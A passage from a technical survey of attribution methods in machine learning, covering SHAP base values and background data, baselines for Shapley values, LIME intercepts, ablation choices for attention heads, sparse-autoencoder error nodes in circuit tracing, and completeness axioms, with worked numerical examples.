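For a linear model, the marginal share of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and its background mean. If a new background raises that mean by δ, the base value φ0 rises by the weight times δ and the feature's share falls by the same amount. A company that explains a rejected loan against all applicants and then against approved applicants will therefore report different base values and different reasons for the same decision.

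The base value φ0 varies from one random background sample to another. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 rows has a standard error of 0.03. Because φ0 and the features' shares always add up to f(x), any error in φ0 shifts the sum of the shares by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often such variation changes an explanation. They kept a trained model fixed, drew 100 background rows five times with different random seeds, and compared the five explanations of each prediction. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs for a transformer model. A method that chooses representative rows reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.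 Some of the variation may instead come from the software's random sampling of coalitions, which the experiment could not fully control.

The shares changed little in these experiments, even when their order changed. The top features often have similar shares, so a small error can swap their order. Anyone who measures stability by the distance between two lists of shares will miss these changes in order.

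A common way to stabilize the result is to use the centres of a few clusters of similar rows as the background. This made the results consistent across runs, but they differed from an explanation based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit records, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than a randomized benchmark in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for randomly drawn rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that the cluster centres form a different background, so the shares are measured relative to a different reference and are not simply less accurate.

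By contrast, *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute made from slag, found very similar importance scores and rankings with backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows. But it averaged the absolute shares over a whole test set, which cancels much of the error in individual explanations. Its result therefore supports using small backgrounds to describe a model in general, but not to explain an individual prediction, such as why one applicant was refused a loan.

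*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference as long as the two have the same distribution. It adds that a heavily skewed or manipulated background can distort SHAP explanations substantially. This matters when a company being audited supplies the background data.

A skewed background can also be intentional. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background rows that resemble the anomaly. The base value is then the average output for similar cases, and the shares account for the difference between this case's output and that average. But each anomaly has its own base value, so shares from different charts are not directly comparable.

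The effect on people who read the explanations is harder to predict. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight removal rules with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases in total, using the same interface for every rule. The table shows odds ratios for five of the rules. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each rule with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average over all explanations.

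| Removal rule | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No rule reliably improved the analysts' accuracy, but several made them more confident. The zero baseline did best on an automated test that deletes the top-ranked features, yet analysts found its explanations the most confusing, possibly because zero is an odd reference for features such as age or account balance. The study did not test this possibility, and its results cover only tabular data.

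### Attempts to find a neutral reference

The base value would be less arbitrary if there were a reason to treat its reference input as neutral. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) base the choice of reference on the decision that the model supports. If a bank refuses credit when the predicted risk of default exceeds 0.5, the baseline is an input for which the model outputs 0.5. If an applicant's attributions then sum to a positive number, the features pushed the predicted risk above the threshold.

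Many inputs give an output of 0.5, so the method adds a fairness condition to choose among them. In a single-layer network, every feature with a positive weight takes the value at the same percentile p of its distribution, and every feature with a negative weight takes the value at percentile 1 − p. The output goes from its minimum at p = 0 to its maximum at p = 1, so if it changes continuously, some p must give 0.5, and a simple search finds it. For deeper networks, the method repeats the search backward through the layers, which produces many baselines. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

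They compared this neutral reference with four others on 100 synthetic datasets and a dataset of credit card defaults. As they removed features, only the neutral reference brought the model's absolute log-odds steadily down to zero in every dataset. That is weak evidence in its favor, because they chose it to have log-odds of zero. In another test, they replaced the top-ranked features with averages and retrained the model. The neutral reference did best on the credit data, but drawing references from the data did best on the synthetic datasets.

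The decision threshold is a more useful reference for explaining a decision than for explaining a risk. Suppose a bank's model predicts a risk of 0.8 for an applicant and 0.2 on average. If φ0 is the neutral threshold of 0.5, the attributions sum to 0.3 and explain why the bank refused the applicant. If φ0 is the average prediction, they sum to 0.6 and explain why the applicant is riskier than average.

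Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, look for neutrality inside the model. They split the output into separate effects of every group of features, where a group's effect is the part of its value that no smaller group explains:

U(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all T contained in S

A feature's Shapley value is the sum of the interaction effects of all feature groups that contain it, with each effect divided equally among the group's members. Ren and colleagues prefer the baseline that requires the fewest such effects to explain the model.

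The paper's example is f = w·(xp − 2)·(xq − 3) at (3, 4), where the output is w. With the baseline (2, 3), only the pair has a nonzero effect, so each feature gets w/2. With the baseline (1, 1), the effects are 2w for the empty set, −4w for xp, −3w for xq and 6w for the pair, which gives shares of −w for xp and 0 for xq. The paper describes these shares as incorrect. But the base value φ0 is now 2w, and the shares sum to −w, which is exactly the difference between the output and φ0. The arithmetic is therefore right, and the objection has to be that (1, 1) is a poor point of comparison.

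Since nobody can list all groups of pixels in an image, Ren and colleagues use an approximate method to learn a baseline with few effects of small groups. To compare baselines, they masked parts of images and measured how many of the original effects survived and how many new ones appeared. Lower is better:

| Baseline | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
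| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline scored best, as expected, because the measure is so close to its training goal. More informatively, zero was much worse than the mean on digits but somewhat better on photographs. For synthetic functions, Ren and colleagues used the same principle of fewest effects to derive the shares they count as correct. The learned baseline gave 100% of these shares, compared with 83% for zero and 73% for the mean. The gap was smaller on a decision tree whose structure determined the correct shares, with 96.8% for the learned baseline and 93.0% for zero.

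### LIME's fitted intercept

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) also explains a prediction with φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φn·zn. It switches features on and off at random, records the outputs, and fits this formula to them by weighted linear regression. The masked inputs closest to the original get the largest weights. The intercept φ0 is fitted along with the other coefficients, so it doesn't have to equal the model's output for any input.

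KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, uses the same kind of regression with different weights. Sarpong and Commey explain that its weights are infinite for the empty and full coalitions. The fit must therefore pass through both points exactly, which forces φ0 = v(∅) and makes the shares sum to f(x) − v(∅).

In the product example with baseline (0, 0), the four coalition values are 1, 1, 1 and 7, and no formula without a product term can match all four.

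| Regression weights | Intercept | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Fitted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Equal for all four coalitions | −0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Full 4, one feature 2, empty 1 | −1.67 | 4 | 4 | 6.33 |

The last row imitates LIME by giving more weight to coalitions near the full input. Compared with equal weights, the fitted output is closer to 7, but the intercept is further from the true value at the baseline, and both shares are larger. The intercept, −1.67, is not the function's output at any of the four points. A LIME chart therefore has two remainders, the intercept and the gap between the fitted and real outputs. KernelSHAP removes the gap at the full input by shifting the error to the single-feature coalitions, where its formula predicts 4 and the function outputs 1.

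### Heads and layers as players

The players can also be a network's own attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. A coalition's value is then the network's output after the analyst ablates (disables) every player outside the coalition. The base value is the output with all players ablated, so it depends on what replaces them.

The two-head example in the section on direct logit attribution held the normalization scale fixed, so each head's Shapley value is the contribution given there, and the constant row is the base value. Zero ablation gives a base value of 0.1 and ranks head A first if the value biases stay inside the heads, but it gives 0.8 and ranks head B first if the software has folded those biases into the layer. Mean ablation gives 1.8 and ranks A first in either case. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes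 both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a component to be neutral at zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that replacing a component's value can cause. Deletion removes the information the component carried, and spoofing inserts wrong information. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two equally common inputs apart. If that information is deleted, the best the classifier can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer.

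To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replaced a component's output with a constant, chosen by gradient descent to harm the model's predictions least. They compared this optimal ablation with other methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Counterfactual ablation, the last row below, replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The loss measures how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model.

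| Ablation | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampled (value from a random other prompt) | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the loss that the usual methods measure. Optimal ablation had to give the lowest loss, because it minimizes the loss, but the correlations are separate evidence that zero ablation ranks components differently from the other methods. The agreement with counterfactual ablation is only as persuasive as that method, which depends on what a person chooses to change in the prompt.

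These figures differ from Shapley values because each measures only the effect of removing one component from an otherwise intact model, which is that component's contribution when it is added last. Shapley values also average over coalitions in which most components are ablated, so the replacement values probably matter even more for them. With optimal ablation, the analyst would also have to decide whether to find new constants for every coalition, since the best constant for one head may change when others are missing.

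The choice of ablation doesn't always change the main result. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 Small on factual recall, and the first MLP layer ranked first whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from another prompt, although the size of the measured effects varied with the replacement. A single dominant component can apparently keep its rank under changes that reorder the weaker ones.

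Where a head is zeroed can matter as much as the value that replaces its output. A head's output passes through an output matrix that mixes it with the outputs of the other heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing a head before this matrix with zeroing the corresponding entries after it, an easy coding mistake. On a copying task with 144 heads, the effects measured by the two procedures had a correlation of 0.057, and no head ranked in the top five under both. Only zeroing before the matrix isolates a head, so zeroing after it defines a Shapley game whose players are not heads.

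In some games, the empty coalition has a natural value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) treats attention heads as players but measures the entropy of their patterns instead of the model's output. With no heads there is no pattern, so v(∅) is zero without any ablation. The shares describe how varied and redundant the heads' attention is and can't explain a logit. The method also keeps only the effects of single heads and pairs, so its shares may not sum to v(N).

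### Shapley residuals

An exact sum doesn't show whether the components acted independently. Kumar and colleagues compare two functions at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that have a mean of zero:

f1 = x1 + x2 + x3

f2 = x1 + 2·x2·x3

The functions f1 and f2 both have an output of 3 and a base value of 0, and every share in both attributions is 1. But a small increase in x2 raises f2 twice as much as the same increase in x1, while the two increases have equal effects on f1.

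The first function produces an additive game, in which each player adds the same amount to every coalition:

v(S) − v(∅) = Σ [v({i}) − v(∅)], summed over the players i in S

A Shapley residual measures how far a player is from this ideal. For the product example with baseline (0, 0), the four coalitions form the corners of a square, with an edge for each way a feature can join a coalition. The feature x1 adds 0 on the edge from the empty coalition and 6 on the edge from {x2}. Kumar and colleagues look for a game for x1 alone whose value changes by 0 and 6 on those two edges, and by 0 on the two edges where x2 joins.

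No such game exists, because its changes would have to add up to 0 along one route from the empty coalition to the full one and to 6 along the other. The least-squares approximation is off by 1.5 on each of the four edges, and its changes add up to 3, x1's Shapley value, along both routes. These four errors form the residual, a vector with Euclidean norm 3. The residual is zero only if the player's contribution is the same for every coalition.

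The residual, like the shares, depends on the baseline. With the baseline (1, 1), x1 adds 1 or 3, the misses shrink to 0.5 and the residual's length falls to 1. A baseline that makes the game more additive isn't necessarily the one Ren and colleagues would choose. Their criterion favours (0, 0), where a single effect of the pair explains everything above the base value, even though the residual there is three times as long. Adding a constant to the function changes φ0 but not the residual, because the constant cancels in every difference.

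Under conditional removal, a residual can also come from correlation between features in the data. In the example f = x1 + 3·x2, the features don't interact in the model, but both residuals have length 2α, so they grow with the correlation. The cause of a large residual therefore depends on the removal rule.

Kumar and colleagues show why this matters with a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the hour and the light level. In one case, the light level was 320 and the hour was 10:

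| Known features | Average predicted probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Knowing the light level raises the probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. These effects average −0.04, so a SHAP chart would show light as nearly irrelevant, although the prediction depends on it heavily. The shares of light and hour, −0.04 and −0.19, sum to −0.23, which is the prediction (0.01) minus the base value (0.24).

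Contributions can cancel completely. In an invented admissions model, f = g + d − 2·d·g, where g encodes the applicant's gender, d encodes the department, and both average zero. For an applicant with g = 1 and d = 1, the output and the base value are both 0. Gender contributes 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, and so does the department. Each feature's contributions average to zero, so the chart has no bars, even though a male applicant to the same department would have had an output of 2 and been admitted.

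Computing exact residuals requires the value of every coalition, so it is feasible only up to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether seeing the residuals helps people make better decisions. For a larger model, an analyst can at least report the spread of a component's effects across the sampled coalitions alongside their average. In the office example, the analyst would report the effects of +0.16 and −0.24 alongside their average of −0.04.

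## Reconstruction error in attributions to sparse features

A single neuron or attention head often responds to many unrelated things, so its contribution to a logit can be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activation at one layer as a sum of vectors from a large learned dictionary. Only a few of these dictionary features are active on any one token. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. Neither method reproduces the activation exactly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

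x = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + … + b + ε

Here fi is the strength of feature i and vi is its vector. The decoder bias b is a learned constant that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, and the error vector ε is the original activation minus its reconstruction.

If x is the final residual stream and the normalization scale ρ is frozen, the logit becomes

logit = Σ fi·(w·vi)/ρ + w·b/ρ + w·ε/ρ + k

The second and third terms do not belong to any feature, and k is the constant from the final shift and the unembedding bias. The sum is exact no matter how poorly the dictionary reconstructs the activations.

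### The decoder bias

The decoder bias b is the reconstruction when every feature is off, so it acts as a base value. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes a version in which the encoder subtracts b from the activation before computing the features. The features then represent the activation's difference from b, much as mean-centred contributions represent a component's difference from its average.

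The division between b and the features is partly arbitrary. Suppose feature A has a strength of 5 on this input and never falls below 3 on any input, and each unit of strength adds 0.4 to the logit. One can lower A's strength by 3 everywhere and add 3 times its vector to b without changing any reconstruction:

| | Original | Constant part moved to b |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Feature B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
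| Decoder bias | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Error | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The same ambiguity arises with folding in an attention layer. Here the training objective helps to resolve it, because a penalty on the features' total strength, such as the one Marks and colleagues used, favours the second column.

Real dictionaries contain many dense features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun and colleagues removed the directions these features span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features, so dense features reflect something in the model rather than an accident of training. Some track a token's position in the text, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. The decoder bias therefore does not capture everything that a model represents on most inputs.

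### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. The researchers treated each error vector as a node in the model's computation, alongside the features, and scored errors and features in the same way.

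The main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". A node's score estimates how much the model's preference between the verb forms would change if the node took its value from a matching sentence whose subject differs in number. The decoder bias is the same in both sentences, so it cancels and doesn't need a node. When there was only a single input, the score instead estimated the effect of setting the node to zero. The bias would not cancel in that case, but it still has no node.

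Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. This comparison favors the features because each error node is an entire vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the performance that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only the MLP and attention errors disrupted it less. *RelP* (2025), which tests a faster attribution method on the same task, reports the same pattern.

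The errors therefore contain information that the model needs. Part of the difference between locations probably arises because a residual-stream autoencoder must reproduce the results of all earlier layers, whereas an error in an MLP autoencoder affects only what one layer adds.

### How attribution graphs handle errors, biases and scales

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues also trace how features affect one another. They replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With the largest transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy cases.

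To study one prompt, they add each MLP layer's error back as a constant and hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at their recorded values. The result matches every activation and logit of the original model on that prompt. An attribution graph then has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

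edge = as·(vs·J·et)

where as is the strength of s, vs is the vector it writes, et is the direction that t reads, and J is the linear map between them. (A feature that writes to several layers has one such term for each.) For an error node, the error vector replaces as·vs. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

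J divides by the recorded normalization scales, so no edge represents a node's effect on a scale. This becomes a problem when researchers change a feature and compare the local replacement's response with the real model's. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization is why the size of the response can be far off even when its direction is roughly right.

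The attribution graph has no node for biases. The published equations for the cross-layer transcoder contain no decoder bias, so any constant in an MLP layer's output must be assigned to either the features or the error node. If a transcoder has a decoder bias b, its features and error sum to the MLP output minus b, and the graph omits the effect of b unless the software adds it separately. The same applies to attention biases and normalization shifts in models that have them. The description of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, also lists only features, error nodes and input tokens as sources of effects.

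### Completeness and replacement scores

The edges sum correctly whether the error nodes are small or dominate the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much influence comes from errors. They first replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. The total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

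The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that traces back to token embeddings. The remaining influence traces back to errors, because embeddings and errors are the only nodes without inputs. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or embeddings, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. Despite its name, it doesn't test whether contributions sum to a target.

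Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and that feature gets half of its input from an embedding and half from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is (1 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.5)/1.8 = 0.67, which is higher because the feature's contribution to the logit counts as explained even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained.

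Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one example prompt in the 18-layer model:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, but errors account for 39% of the influence in the first graph and 63% in the second. Path length probably explains much of this difference. On another prompt, the average path from embedding to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If about 20% of the influence is lost to errors at each step, 60% remains after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

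Readers usually see a smaller graph, because the software prunes nodes with little influence. If pruned nodes count as errors, the completeness score falls as the graph gets simpler. For a prompt about an invented acronym, the results were:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

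None of these scores is a percentage of the logit. Edges of +5 and −5 cancel in the sum but count as 10 units of influence. A completeness score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that features explain 80% of the output.

### A dictionary for the unembedding matrix

*Sparse Readout Prism* fits its autoencoder to the unembedding matrix rather than to activations. It writes each token's column as an average column μ plus a sum of features plus a residual. The average acts as a decoder bias and cancels when the target is the difference between two tokens' logits.

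The margin of 4.31 logits mentioned in the opening section is that of "verify" over "assume" after the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to":

| Quantity | Logits |
|---|---|
| Exact margin | 4.31 |
| DLA total | 4.35 |
| Part of the DLA total from features | 4.26 |
| Part of the DLA total from the autoencoder residual | 0.09 |

The features alone fall 0.05 short of the exact margin, which is less than the 0.09 residual, because DLA's own error partly cancels it.

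Much larger cancellations can occur inside a total. In the same example, ordinary DLA attributes only 0.7 logits to the last layer. Features related to verifying and checking contribute 3.5 there, but features for "assume" and similar verbs, together with others, offset most of this. Errors can cancel in the same way. If the errors at two layers contribute +2.0 and −1.9, a chart with a single error row would show 0.1, even though either error's contribution might be larger than that of any named feature. Adding the absolute values of the errors would reveal the cancellation.

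The example is also more accurate than most. Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, the residual had an average absolute size of 0.69 logits and a maximum of 10.4. In 7.4% of cases, the features alone favoured the wrong token. The average residual was about the same size for narrow and wide margins, so the residual matters most when two tokens are nearly tied.

A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better predictions. For Gemma-4-E2B, doubling both the number of dictionary features and the number active at once raised the explained variance of the unembedding matrix from 71% to 83%. But when the reconstructed matrix replaced the original, the model's top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases, down from 62% with the smaller dictionary.

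### What the error contains

An error node makes the attributions add up to the correct total, but it can also be seen as a part of the model's computation that the dictionary has failed to describe. Treating it only as a correction term would be enough if errors were small and random, but Engels and colleagues found that they are highly structured. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, linear functions of the original activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself.

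The part of the error that a linear function can predict shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that the autoencoder has not yet learned. In middle layers, the remaining, nonlinear part stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different widths when the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries alone may never remove it, although it shrank slightly in some other layers. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret.

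Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. Gurnee had earlier found that autoencoder errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. According to Engels and colleagues, later studies found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. Reconstruction errors therefore seem about as harmful as other realistic changes of their size, which is still a reason not to treat them as noise.

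How much an error node matters also depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the features behind the refusal. The average reconstruction error for that model was 21.7%, but the average is a poor guide to unusual inputs like this one, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand.

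In one Gemma 2 9B layer, Engels and colleagues could predict 6% to 10% of the total error from the reconstructed outputs of earlier components. So error nodes could in principle receive edges from those components, but most of the error would still have no known source.

### Using neurons instead

Attributing an output to neurons requires no reconstruction, so it avoids both the decoder bias and the error vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that using neurons doesn't require much larger circuits. On the same agreement tasks, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

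This result is not directly comparable to the 1,500 neurons that Marks and colleagues needed for half the performance, because the two studies used different models and different definitions of a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted individual entries of vectors such as an MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues used the values inside the layer, just after the nonlinear function, and found that circuits built from these were about 100 times smaller than those built from output entries. They also used the attribution method from *RelP*, which gave better results than integrated gradients.

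A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features more interpretable than neurons, even when they set weak neuron activations to zero. Using neurons also doesn't remove the normalization problem, since Arora and colleagues still freeze the RMSNorm scale when they compute their attributions.

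## What completeness axioms require and what they leave open

A method satisfies completeness when its contributions add up to a required total, but researchers don't always use the same total. Most use the output f(x), its difference from the output at a baseline, or the difference v(N) − v(∅) between the values of the full and empty coalitions.

| Target | Methods that meet it | What they leave out |
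|---|---|---|
| f(x) | gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases; full gradients, which also give each bias a contribution; LRP with a rule that conserves relevance | nothing |
| f(x) − f(x′) | integrated gradients; Shapley values with a single reference; DeepLIFT, if the network does not multiply two input-dependent values | f(x′) |
| f(x) − average output | expected gradients; SHAP with background data | the average output |
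| v(N) − v(∅) | Shapley values of any game | v(∅) |

The last target is the most general because v can measure a loss or an entropy as well as the model's output. When v measures the output with absent features replaced, the target matches the second or third row.

Under the conservation rule in Sarpong and Commey's survey, LRP's contributions sum to f(x). The survey also groups LRP with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as methods whose contributions sum to the change in output from a baseline. This grouping is correct only when the output at the baseline is zero, because f(x) then equals the change.

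Some works use "completeness" to mean something other than a sum. Srinivas and Fleuret call a heatmap complete if some formula can recover f(x) from the heatmap and the input. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. This kind of completeness is a property of rankings, so the theorem doesn't rule out contributions that add up to a target.

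### Why the inputs cannot account for every output

A method satisfies sensitivity if an input that never affects the output always gets a contribution of zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that such a method needs a baseline. If a function always outputs 3, the contributions are all zero, so they can sum to f(x) − f(x′) = 0 but not to f(x) = 3.

The methods in the first row of the table avoid the contradiction in different ways. Gradient times input is complete only for ReLU networks without biases, which can't produce a constant output of 3. Full gradients assign the 3 to a bias. LRP violates sensitivity if its rule splits the 3 equally among the inputs.

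Srinivas and Fleuret derive a related result from the observation that D scores can't summarize the D + 1 parameters of a linear model. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear rule, w·x + b, within each. If the scores depend only on this rule, some different rules must produce the same scores, so those scores can't determine the output. The argument requires scores that vary continuously with the weights and the bias. Without continuity, one score could store two numbers by interleaving their digits, but it couldn't be read as an explanation.

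Their example is a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives these contributions:

| Input | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

At all three inputs, raising x1 has three times the effect of raising x2. Yet x1 has the larger contribution at only one of them, because the line from the baseline first crosses the lower region, which adds 1 to x1's contribution and 3 to x2's. After (1, 1), each further unit adds 3 to x1's contribution and 1 to x2's.

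Srinivas and Fleuret consider these contributions counterintuitive. Gradient times input gives (4.5, 1.5), (6, 2) and (12, 4), which keep the ratio of 3 to 1. The sums are the same under both methods, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either one.

Their function outputs 0 when only one input is above 1, so it has jumps, but the jumps don't cause the pattern. The following continuous function obeys the same two rules and gives the same contributions:

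f = [x1 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1)] + [3·x2 − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)]

Each bracket depends on one input. As the inputs go from 0 to 4, the first bracket rises by 10 and the second by 6, so (10, 6) is a sensible account of how the output reached 16. The gradient (3, 1) describes how the output would change if the inputs rose further.

### How much freedom remains

With n components, completeness is one equation with n unknowns. Adding numbers that sum to zero to the contributions in a complete attribution therefore produces another complete attribution. For 2·x1 + x2 + 3 at (1, 2) with a baseline of zero, the contributions (2, 2) and (102, −98) both sum to the required 4.

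Adding linearity and symmetry to completeness rules out little more. Linearity requires the contributions for a weighted sum of functions to be the same weighted sum of the functions' contributions. Symmetry requires two inputs to receive equal contributions if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have the same value as each other in both x and the baseline x′. A method that divides f(x) − f(x′) equally among all inputs satisfies completeness, linearity and symmetry and violates only sensitivity, yet it provides no information about which inputs matter.

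When a function depends on only one input, completeness and sensitivity together determine its attributions. Every other input gets zero, so that input gets the whole change in output. With linearity, the same holds for sums of one-input functions, such as the two brackets above. Integrated gradients and single-reference Shapley values therefore agree on such sums.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* extends this to smooth functions whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that a small change in the function causes only a small change in the contributions. Any method with these properties then gives

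contribution of input i = (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi + error

where one can take the derivative at any point in the input space. The errors for all inputs form a vector with a length of at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of inputs, M measures the function's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the function. The error vanishes for linear functions. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the bound permits large differences between methods unless the network is almost linear.

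Completeness, linearity and sensitivity leave open how to divide interactions between inputs. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each input 0.5. If we add ten times the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 to the first contribution and subtract the same amount from the second, the contributions become 10.5 and −9.5. For smooth functions of two inputs, this new method is still complete and linear. It also satisfies sensitivity, because the mixed derivative is zero whenever the function ignores one of the inputs, but it violates symmetry.

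Adding stronger axioms can't always remove the freedom that completeness leaves, because they may contradict completeness. For x1 + x2 at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, the contributions must be 1 and 3, so no method can give equal contributions to the inputs of every symmetric function regardless of their values. A method also can't give zero to every input whose small changes leave the output unchanged. Suppose a function of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and x is −5 at the baseline and 5 at the input. Small changes to x around 5 don't affect the output, but completeness requires x to have a contribution of 1.

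### Theorems that single out one method

By Shapley's theorem, Shapley values are the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, sensitivity and linearity for all games with a finite set of players and v(∅) = 0. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which builds every game from simple ones. In each simple game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of a particular group of players, and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group get nothing, by sensitivity, and those inside it share the 1 equally, by symmetry and completeness. Linearity then determines the shares in every other game.

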